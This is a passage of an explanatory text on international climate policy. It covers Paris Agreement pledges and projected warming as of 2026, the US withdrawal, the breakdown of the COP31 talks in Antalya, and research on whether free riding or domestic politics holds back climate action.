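Harstad's model of pledge-and-review, in which each country goes only a little beyond its own interest, implies wide membership and shallow cuts. The agreement's defenders accepted that the first pledges would be too weak, but expected them to grow over successive rounds. They thought public pledges would expose laggards to criticism at home and abroad. Governments that would act only if others did would be able to see that others were acting. Countries that moved early would make clean technology cheaper for the rest.

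Two sets of experiments tested parts of this argument. In 2016, Barrett and Dannenberg ran another laboratory game, this time letting players review one another's pledges. The review led groups to set higher targets and members to pledge more, but it hardly changed how much they contributed. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022) surveyed Americans about the Paris Agreement. Criticism from foreign countries raised support for complying with it, but less among Republicans, whose party has twice taken the country out of the agreement, than among Democrats. A government that had done part of what it promised could weaken this effect by defending its record.

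### Emissions and pledges in 2026

The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) Emissions Gap Report of October 2026, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). This total includes land use and forestry, unlike the European Commission's 54.1 billion. It was about 0.1 billion tonnes lower than in 2024, but the margin of error is 5.5 billion either way. Emissions from land use fell by about 0.5 billion tonnes, partly because 2024 was an exceptional year for wildfires, while CO2 from fossil fuels rose by around 0.4% to 1.1%.

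Emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. But the agreement's goals require steep cuts, and the pledges fall well short of them. The table gives cuts relative to 2025 emissions.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries carry out their new pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest overshoot | 18% | 45% |

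The pledges for 2035 would deliver a quarter to a third of the cut that the 1.5°C goal now requires, and about half of what the 2°C limit requires. The upper figures include pledges that poorer countries make conditional on money or technology from abroad.

UNEP no longer treats staying below 1.5°C as possible. In its most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and then falls, which would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century. Emissions would have to fall by 5.7% a year until 2035. Harlan (2026) points out in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* that they fell by roughly that much in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy.

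Only about two thirds of countries have submitted new pledges. Many governments need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026), summarising the UNEP report, adds that the countries on track typically chose targets much weaker than their current trends would deliver. That is roughly what one would expect if governments pledged what suited them anyway. Such weak targets also make the rate at which countries keep their pledges a poor measure of the treaty's success, much as perfect compliance was for Kyoto.

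### Projected warming, then and now

Climate Action Tracker, a research project that estimates future temperature from policies and pledges, has published comparable projections since before the Paris conference. The table compares projections of warming by 2100 from the project's December 2015 figures, its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), and the UNEP figures reported in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

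| | Current policies | Pledges for the next 10 to 15 years | Pledges plus long-term targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, 2015 | 3.6°C | 2.7°C | – |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | – |

Current policies now lead to about the warming that the pledges implied in 2015. In that sense governments have collectively roughly kept the promises they took to Paris, and projected warming has fallen by nearly 1°C. The size of the improvement is uncertain because both groups revise their methods. UNEP lowered its estimate for current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between 2024 and 2025, but 0.1°C of that drop came from changes in method, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025).

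Almost all of the progress came in the first six years. In 2021, Climate Action Tracker already projected 2.7°C of warming under current policies. It says collective action has stalled for five years, with advances in some countries cancelling retreats in others. The pledges for 2035 were the best test so far of whether countries would raise their ambition every five years, and they left the projection for near-term targets unchanged at 2.6°C.

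### How much of the change is the agreement's doing?

Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP has credited the agreement with a key role in lowering the projections. This is hard to test because nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, whereas researchers who studied Kyoto could compare countries that had targets with countries that had none. Iran, Libya and Yemen did not join, but they are unsuitable for comparison because they have had wars or sanctions for much of the period. Researchers can still compare the world before and after 2015, but much else was changing as well.

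Some of the slowdown in emissions began too early for the agreement to explain it. World CO2 emissions from fossil fuels barely rose between 2014 and 2016, mainly because China's coal use had levelled off. The German subsidies and Chinese factories that made solar panels cheap also predate the agreement. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have since grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts of the time, and fossil fuels more slowly than predicted. Forecasters in 2015 knew about the Paris pledges or were expecting them, so something else must have caused the errors, most obviously costs.

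National climate laws also cut emissions without a global treaty covering every country. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser (2020) studied the climate laws of 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. Each new law lowered a country's annual CO2 emissions per unit of GDP by about 0.8% in its first three years and by about 1.8% after that. By 2016 the laws together were cutting CO2 emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes a year. Governments had passed nearly all of them before the agreement took effect, though some were preparing for the Paris talks or carrying out Kyoto targets.

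The strongest evidence that Paris changed policy is probably the spread of long-term targets. The agreement aims to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and the Paris conference asked the UN's climate science panel for the 2018 report on 1.5°C, which put the date for net zero CO2 at around 2050. Hardly any country had a net zero target in 2015. Britain wrote one into law in 2019, and the EU, China, Japan and India followed with their own within about two years. So many governments seem unlikely to have adopted the same unusual goal without a shared text to refer to.

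These targets account for the whole difference between 2.6°C and 2.1°C in Climate Action Tracker's projections. Announcing them required little of governments, since the target dates are decades away. Until governments adopt policies to meet them, most of the agreement's plausible effects are promises, and most of the measured fall in projected warming probably has other causes.

### The United States leaves

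The United States has left the agreement twice. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020 and lasted until February 2021, when President Biden rejoined. Trump announced the second on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. The United States is also due to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, under which the agreement operates, on 27 February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin both, and American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would need a new Senate vote.

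Losing the American pledge has a modest direct effect on projected warming. UNEP's estimate of warming if all pledges are fully implemented rose from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C in 2026. Harlan reports that about half of the rise from 2.3°C to 2.6°C came from removing the American pledge. KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* quotes UNEP as also blaming revised figures for past emissions. Climate Action Tracker puts the effect of losing the American targets at only 0.06–0.07°C. All these estimates assume that American policy stays as it is long after Trump's term ends.

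Domestic policy matters more than the legal exit, though the two went together. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal plants ran more. UNEP expects recent US policy changes to add 0.9 billion tonnes of emissions by 2030, about as much as Japan emits in a year. American emissions should still fall, but more slowly.

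If the agreement had rested on a threat to stop cutting emissions when a member defected, the US withdrawal was the time to carry it out, but no member did. *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that by June 2026 no other country had followed the United States out, and China, the EU and Canada were hosting a ministerial meeting together. China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, told the meeting that the process would not slow down "because of the absence of individual countries".

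Their pledges are a better guide than their speeches. In September 2025, eight months after Trump's announcement, China promised for the first time to cut its total emissions, by 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035. At China's current emissions, that is a cut of 1.1 to 1.6 billion tonnes, somewhat more than UNEP expects American policy to add by 2030. But China's emissions had already levelled off as it built wind and solar farms at record speed, and many analysts thought existing policies would achieve the target. The EU pledged to cut emissions by 66.25% to 72.5% from 1990 levels by 2035, giving a range because its members could not agree on a single number. It also adopted a 90% target for 2040, but allowed members to meet up to five percentage points of it with credits from abroad.

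Climate Action Tracker lists Canada and New Zealand, along with the United States, as countries rolling back climate measures. Canada, a host of the June meeting, abolished its carbon charge on consumers' fuel in 2025, and New Zealand has weakened its methane target. These decisions had domestic causes, and there is no evidence that the American exit prompted them.

The remaining members neither retaliated nor made up for the missing cuts. One explanation is that their pledges were close to what they wanted to do anyway, so an American exit gave them little reason to change course. Another is that their reasons for cutting emissions, apart from the treaty, grew stronger. Huang argued that the war in Iran, which disrupted oil and gas supplies in 2026, had strengthened the case for clean energy. The war led some countries to buy more electric cars and others to burn more coal. Both explanations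 suggest that the treaty can withstand an exit because its members' cuts depend little on it.

### The Antalya conference

The parties meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, with Australia leading the negotiations. It ended on 22 November, two days late, without adopting its main political text, the "Antalya Pact". Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026) calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009.

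The draft COP31 pact reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, accepted that warming would exceed it in the coming years, and aimed to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use to 35% by 2035. Das (2026) reports in *COP31 ends with no major deal* that the draft did not mention the transition away from fossil fuels. Governments had agreed on that phrase in Dubai in 2023, and the draft referred to the Dubai decision without repeating the phrase. The EU, the United Kingdom, Panama and others refused to accept the text, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026). Reuters reported that they thought it too weak.

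Accounts differ on who was to blame for the failure. In one account, it was oil producers. Inquisitr, citing the New York Times, reports that a group led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia kept references to fossil fuels out of the text. The EU said it could not support a pact that ignored the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments.

People close to the Turkish presidency gave a different account in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They said Turkey offered three compromises and Saudi Arabia accepted a reference to fossil fuels that relied on earlier decisions. They said the EU then objected to the trade provisions, a sensitive subject because of its border charge. As host, Turkey had an interest in showing that it had nearly succeeded.

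Chatterjee and Kung put most of the blame on the EU. In their account, which relies largely on unnamed delegates, the EU claimed that 130 countries supported a "roadmap" away from fossil fuels, but groups that include more than 100 developing countries did not. Brazil had launched the roadmap as a voluntary initiative when it was host the year before, and these groups objected to putting it in a formal decision. One delegate called the EU hypocritical for buying gas from Africa while asking others to give up fossil fuels. Delegates also complained that the hosts had not consulted several groups in the final days and had released no new drafts between Thursday and early Sunday.

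The dispute was also over money. Developing countries wanted firmer promises from rich ones, including on a tripling of the funds for adapting to a hotter climate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* blames rich countries for blocking finance and oil exporters for resisting the transition. Finance affects emissions as well as fairness. The gap between 11% and 15% in the pledges for 2035 amounts to more than 2 billion tonnes a year, and much of it depends on outside money. Countries whose pledges depend on that money are like country C in the earlier example with side payments, which would lose by cutting deeply unless A and B paid it.

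UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can block a text. A phrase about leaving fossil fuels has an obvious cost for an oil exporter, and nobody offered payment to compensate. The countries that wanted the phrase could also block a text, and they preferred no pact to one without it. Blocking the pact lost them little, because the pledges, reports and five-year cycle continue even when a conference ends without an agreed closing statement. Delegates still adopted decisions on 36 agenda items, including rules for international carbon trading and a further work programme on finance.

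But they could not agree on guidance about what an NDC should contain, or on the programme meant to speed up emission cuts. Both items go to the next conference, in Addis Ababa in November 2027. The second global stocktake follows in 2028, and the next round of pledges is due by 2030.

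## Is free riding what actually holds governments back?

No country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The EU, Japan and Canada had likewise ratified the Kyoto Protocol although the United States did not, and the EU went on to open its carbon market. If governments hold back mainly because others might free ride, the exit of the largest rich emitter should arguably have discouraged the rest. Some political scientists conclude that the main obstacle to climate policy is domestic politics rather than free riding.

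### Kyoto without the United States

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018, in print 2020), Aklin and Mildenberger drew two predictions from the free-riding account. Governments should reciprocate, doing more when others do more and less when others do less, and they should do little unless a treaty keeps free riders in check. Policy data, archives and interviews gave little support for either prediction. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what others did, and with or without a treaty that dealt with free riding.

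The obvious evidence against Aklin and Mildenberger is the Byrd–Hagel resolution of 1997, in which the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate deal that exempted developing countries. The vote looks like a refusal to let China and India free ride, but Aklin and Mildenberger read it as a product of domestic conflict, in which interests that stood to lose from any climate policy used the exemption as an argument against it. Senator Robert Byrd, one of the sponsors, represented West Virginia, a coal state. It is also hard to infer motives from a unanimous vote, since senators who wanted climate action voted for the resolution too. But opponents would hardly have chosen this argument unless they expected it to persuade people, so some Americans probably did object to paying while China did not.

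Canada and Australia changed their positions on the Kyoto Protocol while the United States stayed out of it. Canada ratified in 2002, although it sells most of its exports to the United States, and left only after the Conservatives, who are strongest in oil-producing Alberta, had replaced the Liberals. Australia's conservative government refused to ratify, but Labor ratified within weeks of winning the 2007 election. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that domestic politics explains such reversals better than other countries' behaviour does. That seems right about the decision to join, but the two cases are weaker evidence about emissions, because Australia's target let it emit more than in 1990 and Canada missed its own target by a wide margin.

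### Winners and losers at home

Aklin and Mildenberger propose distributive conflict as an alternative to the free-riding explanation. Within each country, the people who gain from climate policy fight the people who lose from it, and opponents can block the policy even when cutting emissions is in the country's own interest.

Suppose that one of the ten countries is considering the 10 million tonnes of cuts that pay for themselves at home. They cost $50 million a year and spare the country $100 million of damage. If the whole cost falls on five coal plants, each loses $10 million, while each of the country's 50 million inhabitants gains $2. The plant owners will hire lobbyists and the inhabitants won't, so the government may cut nothing. In a country with a large wind industry and a green party in the governing coalition, the same kind of contest might end in a cut of 30 million tonnes.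 (The inhabitants' failure to organise is a free-rider problem too, the one Olson described, but no climate treaty can solve it.)

Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, describe how this conflict changes over time. Climate policy lowers the value of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, while warming lowers the value of assets it threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. Owners whose assets lose value also lose political influence, so cutting emissions now affects who can block later cuts. They expect the conflict to become more bitter as owners face total loss instead of lower profits, a situation they call existential politics. They think governments have paid too little attention to compensating the losers.

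Their most useful distinction is between free riding and obstruction. A free rider hopes that other countries will cut their emissions, whereas an oil exporter hopes they won't, because their cuts reduce demand for its main product. Colgan and colleagues give the example of Saudi Arabia's efforts to undermine the UN science panel's report on 1.5°C. The American threats before the 2025 shipping vote also fit obstruction, since a free rider has no reason to stop others from paying. Such behaviour is good evidence that some governments are doing something other than free riding. But most governments neither lead nor obstruct, and for them both explanations remain possible.

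### What the others should do when one country stops

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) object in *Comment* that standard models of collective action imply neither of Aklin and Mildenberger's predictions, so we cannot tell from the Kyoto record whether free riding matters. The ten-country example shows why.

Without a treaty, each country's dominant strategy is to cut 10 million tonnes a year. If one country stops cutting, the model predicts that the other nine will still cut 10 million tonnes each, which matches the lack of reaction Aklin and Mildenberger found. The model also predicts some cuts rather than inaction. A country that also gains $20 a tonne from cleaner air cuts 30 million tonnes.

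Other free-riding models predict different reactions. The table uses examples from earlier sections to show what the remaining countries do when one stops making extra cuts.

| Situation before the exit | What each of the others does |
|---|---|
| No treaty, every tonne does the same damage | Keeps cutting 10 million tonnes |
| No treaty, damage per tonne falls as total cuts grow (Hoel's two countries) | Cuts more, 10 tonnes instead of 5 |
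| Treaty of three, the other two stay together | Cuts less, 20 million tonnes instead of 30 million |
| Treaty of ten that collapses if anyone leaves | Cuts much less, 10 million tonnes instead of 100 million |

Only the two treaty cases involve the reciprocity that Aklin and Mildenberger looked for, and in both cases countries were already cutting emissions further than their own interest required. The Kyoto evidence counts against the idea that members enforced deep cuts by threatening to retaliate against one another. It can't refute the one-shot model, because in that model nobody makes deep cuts.

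Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) responded with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, and the complaint in the title survives this objection. If free-riding models are compatible with governments doing more, less or the same after another country exits, then thirty years of weak climate policy is not evidence for those models either, because a coal lobby in every capital would produce the same record. A useful test needs a prediction that follows from free riding but not from domestic conflict.

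### Do larger countries price carbon higher?

Nordhaus's model contains such a prediction, because a country that counts only its own damage should charge a carbon price in proportion to its size. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, showed that this holds for a wide range of cost and damage curves. If countries differ only in population, country i's price is

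τᵢ = Pᵢ × b′(A)

where Pᵢ is its population and b′(A) is what one person gains from one more tonne of cuts anywhere. Since b′(A) is the same for everybody, the ratio of two countries' prices equals the ratio of their populations. Allowing the countries to sign a treaty makes the effect stronger, because at most two then join and the largest is always one of them. If governments cared about the whole world's welfare, their prices would not depend on size at all.

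By this formula the United States should charge 2.6 times as much as Japan and 33 times as much as Sweden. In 2020 the average price on a tonne of emissions was $0.73 in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden, the reverse of the predicted order.

Schmidt and colleagues then compared carbon prices with population shares in 195 countries, mostly using 2020 data and counting countries without a price as zero. The estimated price fell by $0.22 for each extra percentage point of world population, a slope statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). They also found no relationship when they left out China and India, or looked only at Europe or only at the 40 or so countries that had a price. They found none after controlling for income, emissions per head, quality of government, dependence on fossil fuel, air pollution and expected climate damage.

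Whether this result contradicts the model depends on the social cost of carbon. The p-value implies a margin of error of about $0.60, so the price could still rise by up to about $0.40 per percentage point. With a global cost of $100 a tonne, the model predicts a rise of $1, which is outside that range, but with Hwang and Tol's $8.40 it predicts a rise of 8 cents, which the test could not have detected.

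The data have two other weaknesses. Carbon prices are only one kind of climate policy, and the United States relies more on tax credits, subsidies and standards. EU members also set much of their policy together, so treating Sweden as a country of ten million acting alone understates the size of its group. But Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, before it joined the EU. With 0.13% of the world's people, it would charge about 13 cents a tonne out of self-interest if each tonne cost the world $100, so free riding does not explain why its tax is far higher.

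The American price is too low for free riding to explain fully. The United States bears between 12% and 17% of the world's damage on the estimates compared earlier, so at a global cost of $100, self-interest alone should lead it to charge at least $12. Free riding can explain why a country charges $12 instead of $100, but not why it charges less than $1. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as domestic opposition or the use of other policies to cut emissions. Free riding would still account for most of the American shortfall in price, but its share of the shortfall in emissions cuts depends on how much damage warming does. On Bilal and Känzig's figures, self-interest alone would lead the United States to cut 86% of its emissions, so free riding can explain at most the last 14%, and most of the shortfall must have other causes. The two camps therefore disagree partly about how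 much damage warming does, although they rarely say so.

People close to the negotiations tend to blame domestic opposition. Schmidt and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of experts from the UN climate convention and its science panel, who rated resistance from special interests, such as emission-intensive industries, as the most important obstacle. They named free riding less often than most of the other options. The survey is useful evidence of the obstacles negotiators encounter, but they may not notice free riding if a government never considers a deeper cut. Another study they cite found that good governance and public belief in climate change best predicted carbon prices, and that fossil fuel use was a key barrier. These are domestic factors, though a country that burns a lot of coal also faces higher costs for cutting emissions and so has more to gain from free riding.

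### Do countries compensate or copy?

If each tonne of emissions does less damage as total cuts grow, we would expect governments to cut less when others cut more. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) tests for this pattern in the climate laws that 199 countries and the EU passed between 1990 and 2024, and in two indexes of policy strictness, which cover 40 and 50 mostly larger economies. Each test relates a country's policy in one year to other countries' policies the year before, controlling for fixed differences between countries and a separate time trend in each.

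In every test, countries did more on climate policy when other countries did more. In an average year a country had about a one-in-three chance of passing a climate law, and when the number of laws elsewhere doubled, its chance the following year was about 19 percentage points higher. When the average strictness score of other countries' policies rose by one point, a country's own score rose by a little under one point.

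Melnick warns that these are correlations, not causal effects. Solar panels became cheaper for every country at about the same time, and every government prepared for the same Paris conference, so policies would have moved together even if governments had ignored one another. Controlling for a smooth trend in each country removes steady growth but not shared bursts of activity.

Melnick's other test uses two American elections that suddenly changed what other countries could expect from the United States. If governments compensate for one another, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. After 2016, the monthly chance that a country passed a climate law fell by about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. After 2020, it rose by 7 points, from an average of about 12%.

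The 2016 result rules out any sizeable compensation, at least in the number of laws. The one-shot model with constant damage also predicts this, so the result does not count against free riding in general. The 2020 result is harder to interpret because the comparison covers more than four years on either side of the election, a period that includes the pandemic, the recovery spending that followed it and the 2021 deadline for new Paris pledges.

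To explain why policies might spread, Melnick supposes that governments are unsure whether a clean economy will pay off. Each has some private information, and one moves before the other. The second government cuts until

(expected payoff from clean policy) × (what its next tonne adds to the global benefit) = (cost of its next tonne)

A large cut by the first government encourages others to cut, because it suggests that this government has seen good evidence. It also gives them the usual reason to free ride. The learning effect is stronger if governments are optimistic enough compared with the risk of investing.

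Suppose that one of the ten countries bears a constant $10 of damage per tonne emitted and thinks a wind programme is equally likely to cost nothing or $40 for each tonne avoided. The expected cost is $20, so the country does nothing. It then sees a neighbour build wind farms and raises its estimate of the chance that the programme will cost nothing to 80%. The expected cost falls to $8 and it goes ahead. If it had known that the cost was $40, the neighbour's example would not have changed its decision. Learning can persuade a country to make cuts that are already in its interest, but other cuts remain subject to free riding.

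Carbon pricing provides direct evidence that countries copy one another. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2023), in *Leadership in carbon pricing encourages other countries to follow*, estimated that a country is more likely to introduce a carbon price if nearby countries or fellow members of international organisations already have one. In their simulations to 2050, a country's carbon price can prevent more emissions abroad, by encouraging imitation, than it does at home. The effect is largest for countries surrounded by others that do not yet price carbon. They conclude that governments need not worry about free riding when they introduce a carbon price.

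That conclusion goes too far, because the models predict whether a country adopts a carbon price, not how high it sets the price. A government can copy its neighbours at little cost by setting a price of $2 a tonne. Neighbours also resemble one another in ways that are hard to measure, and some adopt a carbon price for reasons other than a neighbour's example. Countries that join the EU have to join its carbon market, and exporters to Europe now have to consider its border charge. Still, the results make it less plausible that a country that prices carbon gives its neighbours a reason not to, as is commonly feared.

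Thomas Hale's *Catalytic cooperation* (2018) offers a broader version of the leadership argument. It argues that the tragedy of the commons is a poor model of climate policy because many emissions cuts bring local benefits, some countries want to act more than others, and early action makes later action easier. On this view, it matters more for a treaty to help willing countries start and keep inviting others to follow than to deter free riders. The Paris Agreement works roughly this way.

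### Other countries' pledges and America's

If other countries follow leaders, an American cut may lead to further cuts abroad. Houser, Larsen and Greenstone (2023), in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, tried to estimate the size of those further cuts. They calculated what each country had promised under the Paris Agreement by subtracting its target from an independent forecast of its emissions, usually one by the International Energy Agency. They then divided the rest of the world's promised cuts by the American ones, both in millions of tonnes a year, and called the result the climate reciprocity ratio.

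| Pledges, and what they are measured against | United States | Other countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pledges for 2030, against a 2014 forecast | 1,350 | 5,256 | 3.9 |
| Updated pledges for 2030, against the first pledges | 1,589 | 4,718 | 3.0 |
| Updated pledges for 2030, against a 2019 forecast | 2,258 | 5,750 | 2.5 |
| Net zero targets in 2050, against 2030 levels | 3,244 | 22,757 | 7.0 |

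Measured against a forecast in which emissions follow existing policies after 2030, the ratio for 2050 is 10.8.

If each tonne that a country cut really caused others to cut another 3.9, countries would have much less reason to free ride. Each tonne cut by one of the ten countries would lower total emissions by 4.9 tonnes and save that country $49 in damage instead of $10, so it would cut 49 million tonnes a year out of self-interest.

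But the ratio does not measure how other governments responded to the United States, because it would be just as high if they had ignored the United States when writing their pledges. The United States produces about 11% of the world's emissions, so if every country promised the same percentage cut for its own reasons, the ratio would be about 8. The ratios for 2030 are well below that, which means that other countries promised proportionately smaller cuts than the United States did. The ratios for 2050 are higher mostly because reaching net zero requires a country to eliminate all its emissions, and other countries together have far more to eliminate.

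Houser and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are not causal and measure promised cuts rather than actual ones. Their baseline was a forecast that, like most at the time, underestimated solar and wind power, so some of the promised cuts would have happened without Paris. Of the 77 first-round targets they could convert into tonnes, 20 required no cut below the forecast.

The United States and China gave better evidence of reciprocity in November 2014, when they announced their targets together after nine months of negotiation and said they hoped to inspire others. More than 150 countries had announced their own by the time the Paris conference opened. This suggests an American offer helped to get a deal, and perhaps a Chinese target that would otherwise have come later or been weaker. But other countries did not clearly respond when the United States later left the agreement, which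 suggests their pledges did not depend heavily on the American one.

### Are voters conditional cooperators?

Governments may also hold back because their voters refuse to pay for emission cuts while other countries do nothing. Such voters would be conditional cooperators, like many of the students in the threshold experiments. Unlike free riders, they would be more willing to pay if other countries paid too.

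Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain whether they approved of a carbon tax. A random half read that their own country would introduce the tax, and the rest read that other major economies would do so too. Approval was 53% for a tax introduced alone and 59% for a joint one. People expected the joint tax to bring larger environmental benefits and share the costs more fairly. When the researchers told people that the tax would prevent only a little of the damage from climate change, approval was almost the same whether or not other countries joined.

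In a further experiment, which included Americans, participants chose between pairs of policies with different costs at home and abroad. Raising the monthly household cost at home from a low to a high level (from $53 to $213 in the United States) reduced support by 17 percentage points. Higher costs in other countries reduced support by about a third as much. This is difficult to reconcile with simple self-interest, because a free rider would want foreigners to pay more. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that people may feel pressure to match what people elsewhere pay, or may dislike seeing others bear heavy costs.

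*They reduce, we reduce* (Tam, Ohnuma and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States. Those who thought that other countries were willing to act, or that the major emitters were making substantial efforts, were more likely to support climate policies at home. The link was weaker among people who felt a personal duty to combat climate change. The study did not vary what people believed, so their views on climate policy could instead have shaped their beliefs about other countries. People who care about the climate may notice other countries' efforts more, and people who oppose a carbon tax have a motive to believe that China is doing nothing.

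Experiments avoid that problem, and they suggest that voters respond more consistently when other countries cut emissions than when they raise them. *Domestic provision of global public goods* reports survey experiments in China and the United States in which people who learned that other countries were cutting emissions became more supportive of further action at home. When they learned that others were emitting more, their reaction depended on which country was emitting more and on their own country's record. In an earlier study of 26 countries, support similarly rose when other countries did more but did not clearly fall when they did less. People in that study were also more willing to impose economic sanctions on polluters than to pollute in return, which is somewhat encouraging for advocates of climate clubs.

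More than 120 countries have made part of their Paris pledge conditional on money or on action by others. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) used three experiments to test whether such offers win over the public abroad, with more than 10,000 people in large emitting countries including the United States, China and India. A conditional pledge by another country did not make people want deeper cuts at home. An unconditional pledge did, but only slightly, and only if it went further than the respondent already wanted to go.

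Conditional offers could even backfire. People were less willing to send money and technology to a poorer country that combined a conditional pledge with a weak unconditional one, perhaps because they doubted its commitment. They wanted their own government to attach conditions only to the last part of an ambitious pledge. Aklin and colleagues infer that leaders make conditional pledges mainly to look fair to voters at home, and that addressing climate change "is not fundamentally constrained by bargaining problems between countries".

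An offer to act does not move foreign voters, but in Bechtel and colleagues' experiment they do respond when other economies act. The 6-point gain is modest, though it can turn a doubtful majority for a carbon tax into a clear one. Together the experiments make it unlikely that voters in these countries are simple free riders, or that they would abandon climate policy because another government did. But survey respondents can approve of a tax without having to weigh it against a job in a steelworks. The steelmaker's complaint that foreign mills pay nothing for carbon concerns leakage and competition, and it would remain even if every voter wanted their country to act alone.
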